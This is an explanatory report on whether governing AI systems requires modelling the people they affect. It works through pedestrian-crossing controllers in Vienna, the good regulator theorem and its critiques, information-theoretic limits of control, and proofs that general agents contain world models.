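# Whether governing AI systems must model the humans they affect, and what that modelling requires

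## What does it mean to govern an AI system, and what counts as a model of a person?

To govern an AI system is to keep its effects on people within acceptable bounds. A controller built into the system can do this, as can the developer who trains and monitors it or a public authority that sets rules for it. Some methods depend on predicting or understanding the people affected. Others, such as a fixed limit on what the system may do, work the same way whoever those people are. Control theorists, machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have all asked when a model of people is necessary, but they do not all mean the same thing by "model".

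A pedestrian crossing is a small case of the same problem. The simplest kind runs on a fixed timer, so the light turns green at set intervals whether or not anyone is waiting. A push-button crossing waits for a request. Vienna has about 200 of these. *Intelligent pedestrian traffic lights* (Pelzl, 2019) describes how people press the button and leave before the green, or press it for fun as they walk past, so cars stop when nobody is crossing. *Integration of a Robust Automated Pedestrian Detection System for Signalized Intersections* (Lin, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2019), a report for Florida's transport department, estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of pedestrians never press the button.

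At some Vienna crossings, a camera has replaced the button. Researchers at Graz University of Technology built the system, which monitors a waiting area of eight metres by five and takes about two seconds to estimate reliably whether somebody means to cross. It requests a green light three or four seconds before the person would have pressed a button, and the light stays red if the person walks away. A second version also recognises crutches, walking frames and pushchairs, so that the green light can last longer. Jarke (2024), in *Vienna’s Smart Traffic Lights Are Now Getting Even Smarter*, reports that it is 99 per cent accurate in detecting the wish to cross and at least 85 per cent accurate in detecting mobility problems. For privacy reasons, the researchers developed it with test subjects filmed on campus, so it could be less accurate on an ordinary street. Lin and colleagues tested a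 thermal sensor on the easier task of detecting whether somebody was present, and at a real intersection it placed the request 90 per cent of the time.

All three crossings govern the safety of the same people. The timer receives no information about who is at the kerb, but whoever set the length of the green had to assume a walking speed. The button receives a single signal, from the person who knows whether they want to cross. The camera system receives much more information but has to guess what people need. It also keeps a timer as a fallback, so if it misclassifies a walking aid, the green still comes and lasts at least the old standard duration. The better model of people brings shorter waits and longer greens for those who need them, while the timer still provides the minimum protection.

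### Who governs, and who is affected

All three levels of governing are present in Vienna. A light controller decides when the signal changes, the firm Günther Pichler and the university built and installed the detector, and the city department responsible for traffic lights commissioned it.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a "process model" of the current state of whatever it controls, and updates that model from feedback. The same loop repeats at the level of physical equipment, operators, management and government. If the model is wrong, an accident can happen even when every part is working. In 2014 a reactor exploded during a restart at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The automatic protections worked as designed, but operators and designers believed that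 the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of an earlier catalyst, but the composition had since changed and nobody had tested it again. Government inspectors, short of resources, mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

Leveson describes how controllers work and go wrong. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a stronger and more contested claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In control theory, a regulator is the part that chooses actions to keep outcomes in a desired range.

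Writers on AI governance divide it into levels in different ways. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) describes an environmental layer of laws, guidelines and outside pressure, an organisational layer below it, and an "AI system" layer at the bottom. The bottom layer covers work by designers and developers, such as version control, performance monitoring and health checks. This report places that work at the developer level, and the paper has no separate layer for a controller inside the system. The distinction matters because different information is available at each level. A built-in controller can respond within seconds to one person's hesitation. A developer usually works from records of many people, and a public authority from complaints, inspections and whatever the developer discloses.

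This also applies to people who don't use the system. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of roles from the US standards institute, separates end users from affected individuals and communities, who need not interact with the system. At the crossing, drivers are affected even though they don't press the button. In a more serious case, the UK's online safety watchdog, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into the social network X in January 2026 after reports that people were using X's Grok chatbot account to make undressed images of others and sexualised images of children. Someone in such a picture may never have used X. Even the most detailed model of the user making the request would contain nothing about that person, but a ban on producing such images protects people the system has no information about.

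### Five things that go by the name of a model

The least demanding model of a person is a predictor of behaviour. The Vienna camera is mostly a predictor, working from short-term and long-term cues in how people move, according to TU Graz's *Automated Pedestrian Traffic Light*. Such a predictor can be very accurate without any account of why somebody is crossing. Algorithms that rank social media posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or linger are also predictors, but on a far larger scale.

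A system may also estimate a person's current state, such as whether they are tired, distressed, on crutches or a child. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that uses behavioural and account-level signals to estimate whether a ChatGPT account probably belongs to someone under 18, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the estimate can change over time. A person's state matters partly because it changes what their behaviour is evidence of. According to research cited in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023), radiologists may make as many as 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Yet the algorithms that learn from radiologists' diagnoses typically have no record of how long the doctor had been working, so they learn from the diagnoses of tired and rested doctors alike.

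Goals and beliefs are also separate, and people often confuse them. Lin and colleagues note that pedestrians may think a button is broken if nothing confirms the press. Suppose someone presses the button, waits a little and crosses on red. They may not care about the light, or they may care but believe it will never turn green. A confirmation lamp would help only in the second case, so a model of what the person wants is not enough to choose the remedy.

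*MindZero* (2026) treats a user's beliefs and goals as distinct variables that a machine must infer from everything the user has done so far. It builds on a Bayesian method in which the machine takes a hypothesis about those beliefs and goals, plans forward to predict what someone who held them would do, and gives the hypothesis more weight if the user did it. Doing this exactly can require more computation than any machine can manage, because the number of possible hypotheses is unlimited.

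The usual test of whether a model represents beliefs uses false beliefs. For example, one person puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and another moves it to a box. To predict where the first person will look, a system has to keep that person's belief separate from where the ball actually is. *Knowing me, knowing you* discusses a neural network that learned to pass a test like this, though only with very large amounts of training data.

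The most demanding kind of model is a judgement of what a person would endorse on reflection. *Thoughts on Human Models* separates what people want when they think it over from proxies such as their approval or what looks good to them in the time available. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, borrow the philosophical term for the state in which someone's particular choices and general principles have come to agree. They observe that people make mistakes even in very important decisions, so taking behaviour at face value preserves those mistakes, but that people also differ, which steering everyone towards the same choice ignores. They propose using algorithms to help people think through their own decisions. This kind of model differs from the other four because somebody has to decide how much time, information and calm count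 as reflection, and no record of behaviour contains that decision.

A system can have the first kind of model and lack the last completely. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably restocks staples such as milk. But the owner has a weakness for crisps and has kept it in check by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that crisps get eaten and keeps ordering large bags. Each prediction is correct. The manufacturer has no motive to overfeed anyone, since it profits only if the owner likes the pantry enough to buy another. More data would make the predictions more accurate but wouldn't fix the fault, because the pantry learns what the owner will eat, which is not what the owner wanted help with.

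An audit of Twitter found a milder version of the gap in the fictional pantry example. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-predicting algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They then asked the users which tweets they wanted to see more of. The algorithm did slightly better than recency over all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but worse on political tweets, by 0.18. Neither effect is large, and the first favours prediction.

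A survey answer is also different from a considered judgement. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated wishes, angry and partisan material declined, but the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other political side. The survey could not show whether those users would endorse that on reflection. Platforms also sometimes choose not to model what users value. Young Americans who took part in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought platforms keep ranking by engagement because it suits the business, not because it reflects what users value.

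### Explicit and implicit models

A model of a person can be a labelled part of a system or be spread through it without a label. *Mind Modeling* (2026) argues for the labelled kind in services that adapt to their users, with a set of explicit hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals, emotions and knowledge that the system revises as evidence comes in. An engineer can find and correct an entry such as "thinks the button is broken". A network that learns only to predict clicks has no such entries, but it may still carry information about which users are lonely or fourteen years old, without anyone intending it, if that information helps to predict clicks.

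Implicit information about people is hard to keep out of a system. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even a seemingly neutral task, such as solving puzzles, reveals something about the people who designed the puzzles. By that standard, the fixed timer also contains a very small human model, since its green phase reflects someone's guess about walking speed. Whether a system models people is therefore often a poor question for an auditor to ask, because a developer who never built such a component can honestly answer no even when the trained network contains a good deal of information about people.

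*Knowing me, knowing you* cites reviews of self-driving car research that found mapping observations straight to actions was insufficient. It also cites earlier work in which methods that reason about mental states predicted better than pure pattern recognition. The networks in those comparisons were far smaller than those behind current chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems.

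### Policies, planners and bits

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. "Wait at red, walk at green" is a policy.

A reward function gives a numerical score to situations or actions and represents what an agent or a person wants. For a pedestrian in a hurry, crossing an empty road on red might score 0.2, waiting 0, and stepping in front of a car −1.

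A planner p is the procedure that turns a reward function R into a policy π, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write as p(R) = π in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The planner includes all of a person's good sense, bias and error. With the scores above, a pedestrian whose planner always picks the higher-scoring action walks when the road is empty and waits when a car is coming. A pedestrian whose planner never checks the road and treats every red light as dangerous waits both times. The two pedestrians want the same thing but behave differently, so a machine that infers goals from behaviour has to assume something about the planner.

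Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because guessing "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. The general formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible outcomes x.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X left once Y is known. We can use it to compare the three crossings. Suppose half the people who come near a crossing want to cross, so the uncertainty about whether any one of them wants to cross is 1 bit.

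- The timer runs regardless of who is there, so its signal carries 0 bits about the wish to cross.
- Suppose half of those who want to cross press the button, roughly as in Florida, and nobody else does. A press, which happens a quarter of the time, removes all doubt. Without a press there is still a one-in-three chance that the person wants to cross, an uncertainty of 0.92 bits. The average left over is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69, so the button carries about 0.31 bits.
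- A camera that is right 99 times in 100, whichever the true answer is, leaves 0.08 bits of doubt and carries about 0.92.

These figures measure information about only one variable, whether a person wants to cross. The 0.92 bits don't help the system extend the green light for someone on crutches who needs longer than the standard time. For that, it needs information about the crutches, which the first version of the camera system did not supply.

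## Is it proved that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates?

The first Vienna camera controls a crossing without any information about crutches, and a timer does so without any information about who is at the kerb. Both seem to conflict with the best-known theorem on the subject, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), but that theorem is much weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby wrote that people had always treated building a model as one option among several, and that their proof made it compulsory. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Later theorems come closer to proving what the title says, but they change what "good" or "model" means, or add conditions that many controllers don't meet.

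### The theorem of 1970

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with five sets of events. At an airport, the disturbances D include snow, changing demand and mechanical emergencies. The system events S include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. The regulator events R take place in the control tower. The outcomes Z are everything that may then happen at the airport, and the set G contains only the good outcomes. A function ψ gives the outcome for each combination of a regulator event and a system event.

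The paper begins with a natural test of success, whether the outcome belongs to G, but its proof counts a regulator as successful if the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as low as it can be. The entropy test works even where outcomes have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. Its drawback is that a regulator can pass by making a bad outcome predictable. *A Straightforward Explanation* borrows an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem: a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (about 177°C) has an outcome entropy close to zero.

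A simplified crossing shows how the proof works. Assume that a few extra seconds of green don't matter to drivers when somebody is crossing.

| Who is at the kerb | Light stays red | Short green | Long green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | fine | cars stop for nobody | cars stop for nobody |
| A fast walker | still waiting | fine | fine |
| Someone on crutches | still waiting | still in the road when cars start | fine |

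Suppose the three situations are equally common. The controller chooses suitably in two of them, but when it detects crutches it picks a short or a long green at random, with equal probability. One time in six, somebody is still in the road when cars start, and the outcome entropy is 0.65 bits. If the controller always gives the long green when it detects crutches, every outcome is "fine" and the entropy falls to zero.

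Conant and Ashby's lemma generalises this. Suppose that in some state of the system a regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. Shifting probability from the less common outcome to the more common one makes the overall distribution more uneven, which always lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Therefore, in any state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take must lead to the same outcome.

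An optimal regulator can still choose at random between equally good actions, such as a short and a long green for the fast walker. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. It becomes simpler if, in each state, it always takes the same one of the equivalent actions. The outcomes stay the same, and the regulator's behaviour is now a function h from S to R, so anyone who knew h and the state could predict exactly what it would do. The theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's state.

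The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay constant, or change slowly enough for the regulator's function to change with them. For simplicity, it assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

### Reacting to errors and reacting to causes

A regulator can respond to the effects of a disturbance or to the disturbance itself. Conant and Ashby call these error control and cause control, and illustrate them with a cow. The error-controlled reflex, which is only a reserve, works through a centre in the cow's brain that makes the body generate more heat after the blood has cooled. Under cause control, when ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood can cool. A recorder in the brain therefore shows the temperature rising without any earlier fall.

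Conant and Ashby regard error control as primitive and inferior because it can never reduce the outcome entropy to zero, since some error must occur before it can be corrected. They then discuss cause control, although they add that the theorem covers both. The room thermostat, a favourite example of a good regulator, uses error control. As a reader of *A Straightforward Explanation* pointed out in a comment, it measures room temperature, which is the outcome, and has no access to the weather outside.

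A city that lengthens a green light after complaints uses error control. The second Vienna camera, which recognises a walking frame at the kerb, uses cause control and can prevent the first bad crossing as well as later ones. But its designers had to know in advance which causes to look for, so it may give the standard green to somebody who walks slowly without an aid. A complaint from that person would reach the city whatever the reason for the slowness, so error control needs much less of a theory about people, although it always comes late.

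### Why the proof falls short of the title

The proof describes a regulator by the probability of each action given the system's state, which assumes that the regulator can see the state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, observes that Conant and Ashby first set out a problem without this assumption, then switch without saying so to one that has it. The assumption removes the hardest part of the task for a controller that deals with people, such as the Vienna camera, which has to work out the pedestrian's intention.

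If the regulator can see the state, a device that simply copies the state as its output counts as a model, because the identity function is a function. So does a device that ignores the state and always does the same thing, because a constant function is a function too. On a road with no cars to hold up, a permanent green light for pedestrians would be optimal and as simple as possible, so by Conant and Ashby's definition it would be a model of the pedestrians.

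In the abstract of their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby say that the regulator will be "isomorphic" with the system, which usually means that their parts correspond one to one. They prove only that there is a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, and it may send many states to the same action. In the table above, for example, a simplest optimal controller could give the long green to everyone who is waiting. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI and describes good regulation as a one-to-one relationship, which the proof does not establish. Conant and Ashby themselves discuss several meanings of "isomorphism" and remark that choosing a suitable one could make almost any claim true, including their own title.

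The word "every" in the title is also too strong. Conant and Ashby concede that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be just as successful without being a model. Their simplicity criterion rules out only needless randomness, so a lookup table with a billion entries counts as simple, while a ten-line program with one harmless coin toss does not.

Part of this is easy to repair. Wentworth gives the regulator some other input, from which it could in principle work out the state, and the proof still holds. The regulator's action must still be a function of the state, even though it does not receive the state directly. But this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had worked out the state first. It may go straight from input to action, as a trained reflex does.

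*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which looks for a usable definition of "world model", concludes that the theorem is of little use for neural networks because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Other work still relies on the claim in the original paper's title. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the theorem as evidence for machine consciousness but fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model. According to *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, cognitive scientists have cited the theorem as if it gave their view of the mind mathematical authority.

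### When a regulator has to remember

Wentworth also proves a stronger result, about what a regulator must store. The regulator's problem is like that of a day nurse who examines a patient and leaves a note for the night nurse. The night nurse has only the note and whatever question comes up, such as whether to give a drug or wake a doctor. The day nurse wants the shortest note that allows the best decision on every question.

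Two sets of observations may imply the same probabilities for what is wrong with the patient. The note should then be the same for both, since any difference would waste space. If the observations imply different probabilities, and this changes the best answer to at least one possible question, the notes must differ. The shortest adequate note therefore identifies the probabilities and nothing else. Statisticians call these probabilities, revised given the evidence, a posterior. The regulator must store the posterior, though it may encode it in any way.

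The argument needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator must carry the earlier information forward until it decides.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
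- The later information can pose many different problems. For any two posteriors that differ, at least one of these problems has a different best solution under each.

This result comes much closer to what people ordinarily mean by having a model, because it concerns something inside the regulator, but its conditions are demanding. A system with plenty of spare memory could keep the raw observations instead. One that tolerates slightly worse decisions could store less than the posterior, though the theorem does not establish how much less. The fourth condition matters most, because a regulator that only ever faces one decision needs to remember only what that decision depends on. A theorem about general-purpose AI agents likewise relies on the agent having many possible goals.

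### How much control a bit of information can buy

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) quantifies the value of information to a controller. It compares a controller that acts without any information about the system's current state with one that has some. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control, or, more simply, "blind" and "sighted" control. A hand brake is blind because it does the same thing whatever state the car is in.

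Let X be the state of the system beforehand, X′ its state afterwards and C the controller's action. The inequality is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C).

The left side is the amount by which the controller reduces entropy. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve with the same set of actions, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action. Each bit of information about the initial state can therefore add at most one bit of entropy reduction.

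Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. In the cases where a sighted controller chooses any given action, it does what a blind controller that always chose that action would do, so it can't reduce the entropy of that group of cases by more than ΔH_blind. The sighted controller's only further advantage comes from sorting the initial states into these groups, and the mutual information measures how much uncertainty that sorting removes.

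In a guessing game, for example, a computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, so the initial entropy is 5 bits. The player submits a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string unchanged. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

A blind player can do no better than submit a fixed string such as 11111. The output is then 00000 two times in 32, and its entropy is 4.94 bits. A player who sees the first digit can copy it and guess the rest, which lowers the entropy to 4.85 bits. Seeing two digits lowers it to 4.64, and seeing four lowers it to 2.83. A player who sees all five can always match the string, which lowers the entropy to zero. The first few digits help little because the player still usually guesses wrong.

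ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction a blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution, not just the one the sighted controller faces. In the game, the most favourable start has the computer pick only 00000 or 11111, each half the time. Submitting 11111 then always produces 00000 and removes 1 bit, compared with 0.06 bits from the ordinary start. So an observer who sees a player reduce the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a fall of 2.17, can conclude from the inequality only that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually had four.

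When the blind allowance is large, a controller may need no information. Ear plugs reduce noise without detecting it. Noise-cancelling headphones must detect incoming sound to produce its inverse, and can let voices through while blocking an engine. Touchette and Lloyd explain the difference by the kind of action available. An action that forces many initial states into one final state reduces entropy by itself, whereas an action that only rearranges the states needs information to do so. A footbridge also works without information, since it separates walkers from cars whoever the walkers are.

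Information also doesn't guarantee good control. A player who sees all five digits and always submits the opposite of each has 5 bits of information but achieves nothing. Mutual information is a much weaker requirement than a model, since a wire from a sensor to a switch can carry it.

The result depends on measuring success by entropy. If we score outcomes by desirability instead, the corresponding inequality becomes almost trivial, because the blind controller may start from the state that allows the greatest improvement and take the best action there. No sighted controller can beat that on average. Information usually still helps a controller that has to start from the states that actually occur, but this inequality doesn't measure how much.

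### Dropping the probabilities

Touchette and Lloyd's result requires a probability for every initial state. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) instead uses a single record of what happened, and measures the record's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would print it. A regulator is good if the record is simpler with the regulator on than off, and Δ is the difference in complexity, in bits.

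Ruffini then considers all the pairs of programs, one for the world W and one for the regulator R, that could have produced the observed record x. He assumes that shorter programs are more probable to begin with, and proves that

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant and M(W:R) is the number of bits that knowing one program saves in describing the other. For any single pair, each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves the upper limit on its probability.

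Ruffini concludes from this that a regulator that greatly simplifies the record very probably carries information about the world. That seems too strong, because the inequality limits only the probability of each pair separately. A vast number of pairs may share little information, and their probabilities add up. Ear plugs are again a problem for the claim, because their description is so short that it can share only a few bits with any world, however much noise they remove. Ruffini also acknowledges that no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every record, so an engineer would have to use the size of a compressed file instead.

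Ruffini compares his theorem with the one from 1970 and with the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established in the mid-1970s. Control engineers rely on this principle, which gives "model" a precise meaning. To cancel a certain class of disturbances perfectly, even when the controlled system varies slightly, a controller must contain a working copy of whatever generates those disturbances. For example, to hold a room at exactly 20°C against a constant loss of heat, a controller needs an integrator, a component that adds up past errors, so it can keep supplying heat when the current error is zero. A simple on/off thermostat has no integrator, so the temperature moves up and down around the target.

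Ruffini's comparison also lists the limits of each theorem. The 1970 result uses a weak notion of model and can count outcomes as good regulation merely because they are predictable. The internal model principle is strongest for linear systems whose rules don't change with time, and needs extra conditions elsewhere. It also applies only to perfect regulation, whereas the on/off thermostat regulates imperfectly but well enough for most people.

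### Models that an observer supplies

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) does prove something about every good regulator in deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. A regulator is good if, from some starting point, it and its environment remain forever within a chosen set of states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The regulator doesn't have to see the whole environment.

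The model comes from an observer, who chooses a set of combined states of regulator and environment that all meet the goal and that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the regulator, the observer lists the environment states that can occur with it in this set, and treats the list as what the regulator "believes". Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change reasonably, in that after each action and sensor reading the new list includes every possibility the evidence leaves open. The list may also include possibilities the evidence has ruled out, since the regulator is allowed to forget. The beliefs also always imply that the goal is met.

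This interpretation works for a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer can credit it with one permanent belief, roughly that the door is in a position from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. The interpretation is useful for a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, because the detective's beliefs change with the evidence. Many systems fall between these cases, and the theorem doesn't measure how trivial a model is.

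The observer also has to decide where the regulator ends and its environment begins, what the regulator's goal is, and which set of safe states to use. Another observer could choose differently and attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Conant and Ashby told designers to begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because a theorem that applies to doorstops can't show that a designer needs to build a model.

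### What the theorems require at a crossing

In the table of the simplified crossing, no single action suits both an empty kerb and an occupied one. By Conant and Ashby's theorem, the simplest optimal controller must respond differently to them. It can treat the fast walker and the person on crutches alike. But if the city decides that a long green for a fast walker wastes drivers' time, no single action suits both people, and the controller has to tell them apart. Which differences between people matter to a controller therefore depends on which outcomes somebody has decided to count. The theorem takes the table as given, but filling it in requires knowing how long people on crutches need to cross. In Vienna, the engineers and the city can have that knowledge without the light containing it.

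Wentworth's result applies if the camera detects a person arriving and receives a signal a few seconds later showing whether a tram or an ambulance is coming. Suppose that in one of these cases a 70 per cent chance that the person wants to cross would justify a green light, but a 60 per cent chance would not. An optimal camera then has to store whether the chance was 60 or 70 per cent. If the rule in both cases is to give a green light above 50 per cent, one bit of memory is enough.

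We can apply Touchette and Lloyd's inequality numerically to the three crossings. The uncertain state is whether a red light is wrong for the person at the kerb. Its initial entropy is 1 bit, on the earlier assumption that half the people want to cross. Turning the light green corrects it if red was wrong and makes it wrong if red was right, so a blind controller cannot reduce the uncertainty.

The camera removes 0.92 bits of this entropy, which is all the information its signal carries. The button's signal carries 0.31 bits, but the button removes only 0.19. Half of those who want to cross never press it, so the light is wrong a quarter of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.81 bits. The timer removes none. Everyone who waits at the timer eventually gets a green light, but this calculation doesn't count that.

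Ruffini's test would have the city switch the camera off for a while and compare how well the records of the crossing compress with and without it. A timer can also produce a very regular record, so a good result would not show what model of pedestrians, if any, the camera system contains. Under the internal model principle, a controller that exactly cancelled a regular daily peak, such as the rush to school, would need a clock with the same cycle. But the principle assumes that the source of the disturbance does not react to the controller, and pedestrians do react, by giving up, crossing on red or deciding that the button is broken.

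Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers the kind of success the timer guarantees. Suppose the road is 12 metres wide, the green lasts 12 seconds, and everyone sets off as soon as the light turns green and walks at least one metre a second. Then nobody is in the road when the cars start. Eight seconds into the green, an observer can credit the timer with the belief that everyone has covered at least eight metres. That belief depends only on the clock. If somebody on crutches sets off at half a metre a second, the belief is false, and that person is only halfway across when the cars start. The timer has no sensor that could correct it, so whoever sets the length of the green has to make the correction.

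## Do capable AI agents come to model people even if nobody intends it?

A crossing timer has one job, so whoever sets it can work out beforehand how pedestrians will behave. Developers now build AI agents that pursue whatever goal a user gives them, often over many steps, and nobody can predict how people will react at each step. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which is good at enough goals of this kind must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone built or trained the agent. If the environment includes people, such an agent seems to need a model of them too, whether or not its developers wanted one.

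### Reading probabilities out of an agent's choices

In the theorem, an environment is a set of states. Each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and a world model is an estimate of those probabilities with a known limit on its error. The agent is a policy that chooses actions based on a goal and the history so far. A goal may be a state to reach (now, next or eventually) or a sequence of such sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. A goal may also offer alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

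The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this kind of minimum for every goal up to depth n.

An observer can extract the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Imagine an agent that chases overdue bills, and suppose that 30 per cent of customers pay within a week of a polite reminder. The observer tells the agent to press button A or button B, then send reminders to 25 customers, one after another. The agent succeeds if it pressed A and at most k customers pay, or if it pressed B and more than k pay. It has to choose before any customer has replied, so a good choice depends on what it has already learned about customers.

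The observer asks again with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At k = 6, B wins 66 per cent of the time. At k = 7, A wins 51 per cent of the time, so the best possible agent switches to A. The observer then estimates 7/25, or 28 per cent. An agent with δ = 0.1 may choose wrongly at 7, where the two options are almost equal, but it can't press B at 8, where B wins only 32 per cent of the time. The observer's estimate is therefore either 28 or 32 per cent. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model without anyone looking inside the agent.

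This result is much firmer than the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, under which an observer could attribute a belief to a doorstop. Here the agent's choices determine the numbers, which must be close to the true ones. The result also avoids the weakness of the good regulator theorem, which can count a constant response as a model. But it shows only that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan.

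### How accurate the model has to be

Let p be the true probability of a reaction and p̂ the observer's estimate. Theorem 1 states that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Twenty-five attempts make a goal of depth 51, since each attempt contains two sub-goals and the opening choice adds one. With n = 51, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the limit on the error is √(0.5/45), or about 0.11. This limit is conservative; for the overdue bills, where p = 0.3, the formula allows an error of 0.10, but the estimate could be wrong by at most 0.02.

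For a reaction with a probability of 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, so an estimate of zero, which is off by only 0.01, is well within it. Suppose one customer in a hundred panics on receiving a reminder. In a group of 25 customers, there is a 78 per cent chance that nobody panics. If the observer asks about panic instead of payment, the best possible agent presses A at every k, as it would if panic were impossible. It does the same for any reaction with a probability below about 2.7 per cent.

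An agent can therefore achieve these goals without having learned that anyone panics, though a firm that sends a million reminders would cause 10,000 people to panic. The formula would guarantee the 1 per cent figure to within a tenth of its value only if the agent were competent at goals of depth 22,000, which means 11,000 reminders in a row.

Greater goal depth can make up for a high failure rate, because n − 1 and 1 − δ are multiplied together. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) on goals of depth 451 has the same limit as the agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 51.

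Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about these agents, because each failed completely at some goals. All of them already contained an explicit model that they used for planning, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour but doesn't test whether an agent built without one acquires it.

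### Agents that look only one step ahead

The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which Richens and colleagues call myopic. Their Theorem 2 shows that even if such an agent is optimal at every goal it must reach directly after its first action, an observer who knows its full policy can't put any limit on any probability.

This is because a myopic agent only has to know which action is best. If a polite reminder and a stern one work equally well, either choice is optimal, whether they work on 1 or 99 per cent of customers.

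A myopic agent, which considers only the immediate result of its action, can still carry information about people. If an optimal agent chooses between a stern reminder and another one, its choice reveals which one customers respond to more. A social media feed that always shows the post most likely to get the next click contains a ranking of posts by how likely each user is to click on them. This ranking isn't a world model, because it doesn't give the probability of a click or predict what the user will do afterwards.

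### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see the whole state of its environment. Neither assumption holds for most systems that deal with people. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some drawbacks.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin between A and B every time, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker. With 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, the observer can be sure of estimating a probability of 0.5 only to within 0.19, compared with 0.11 before.

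The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state. It needs knowledge only for the opening choice between A and B, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

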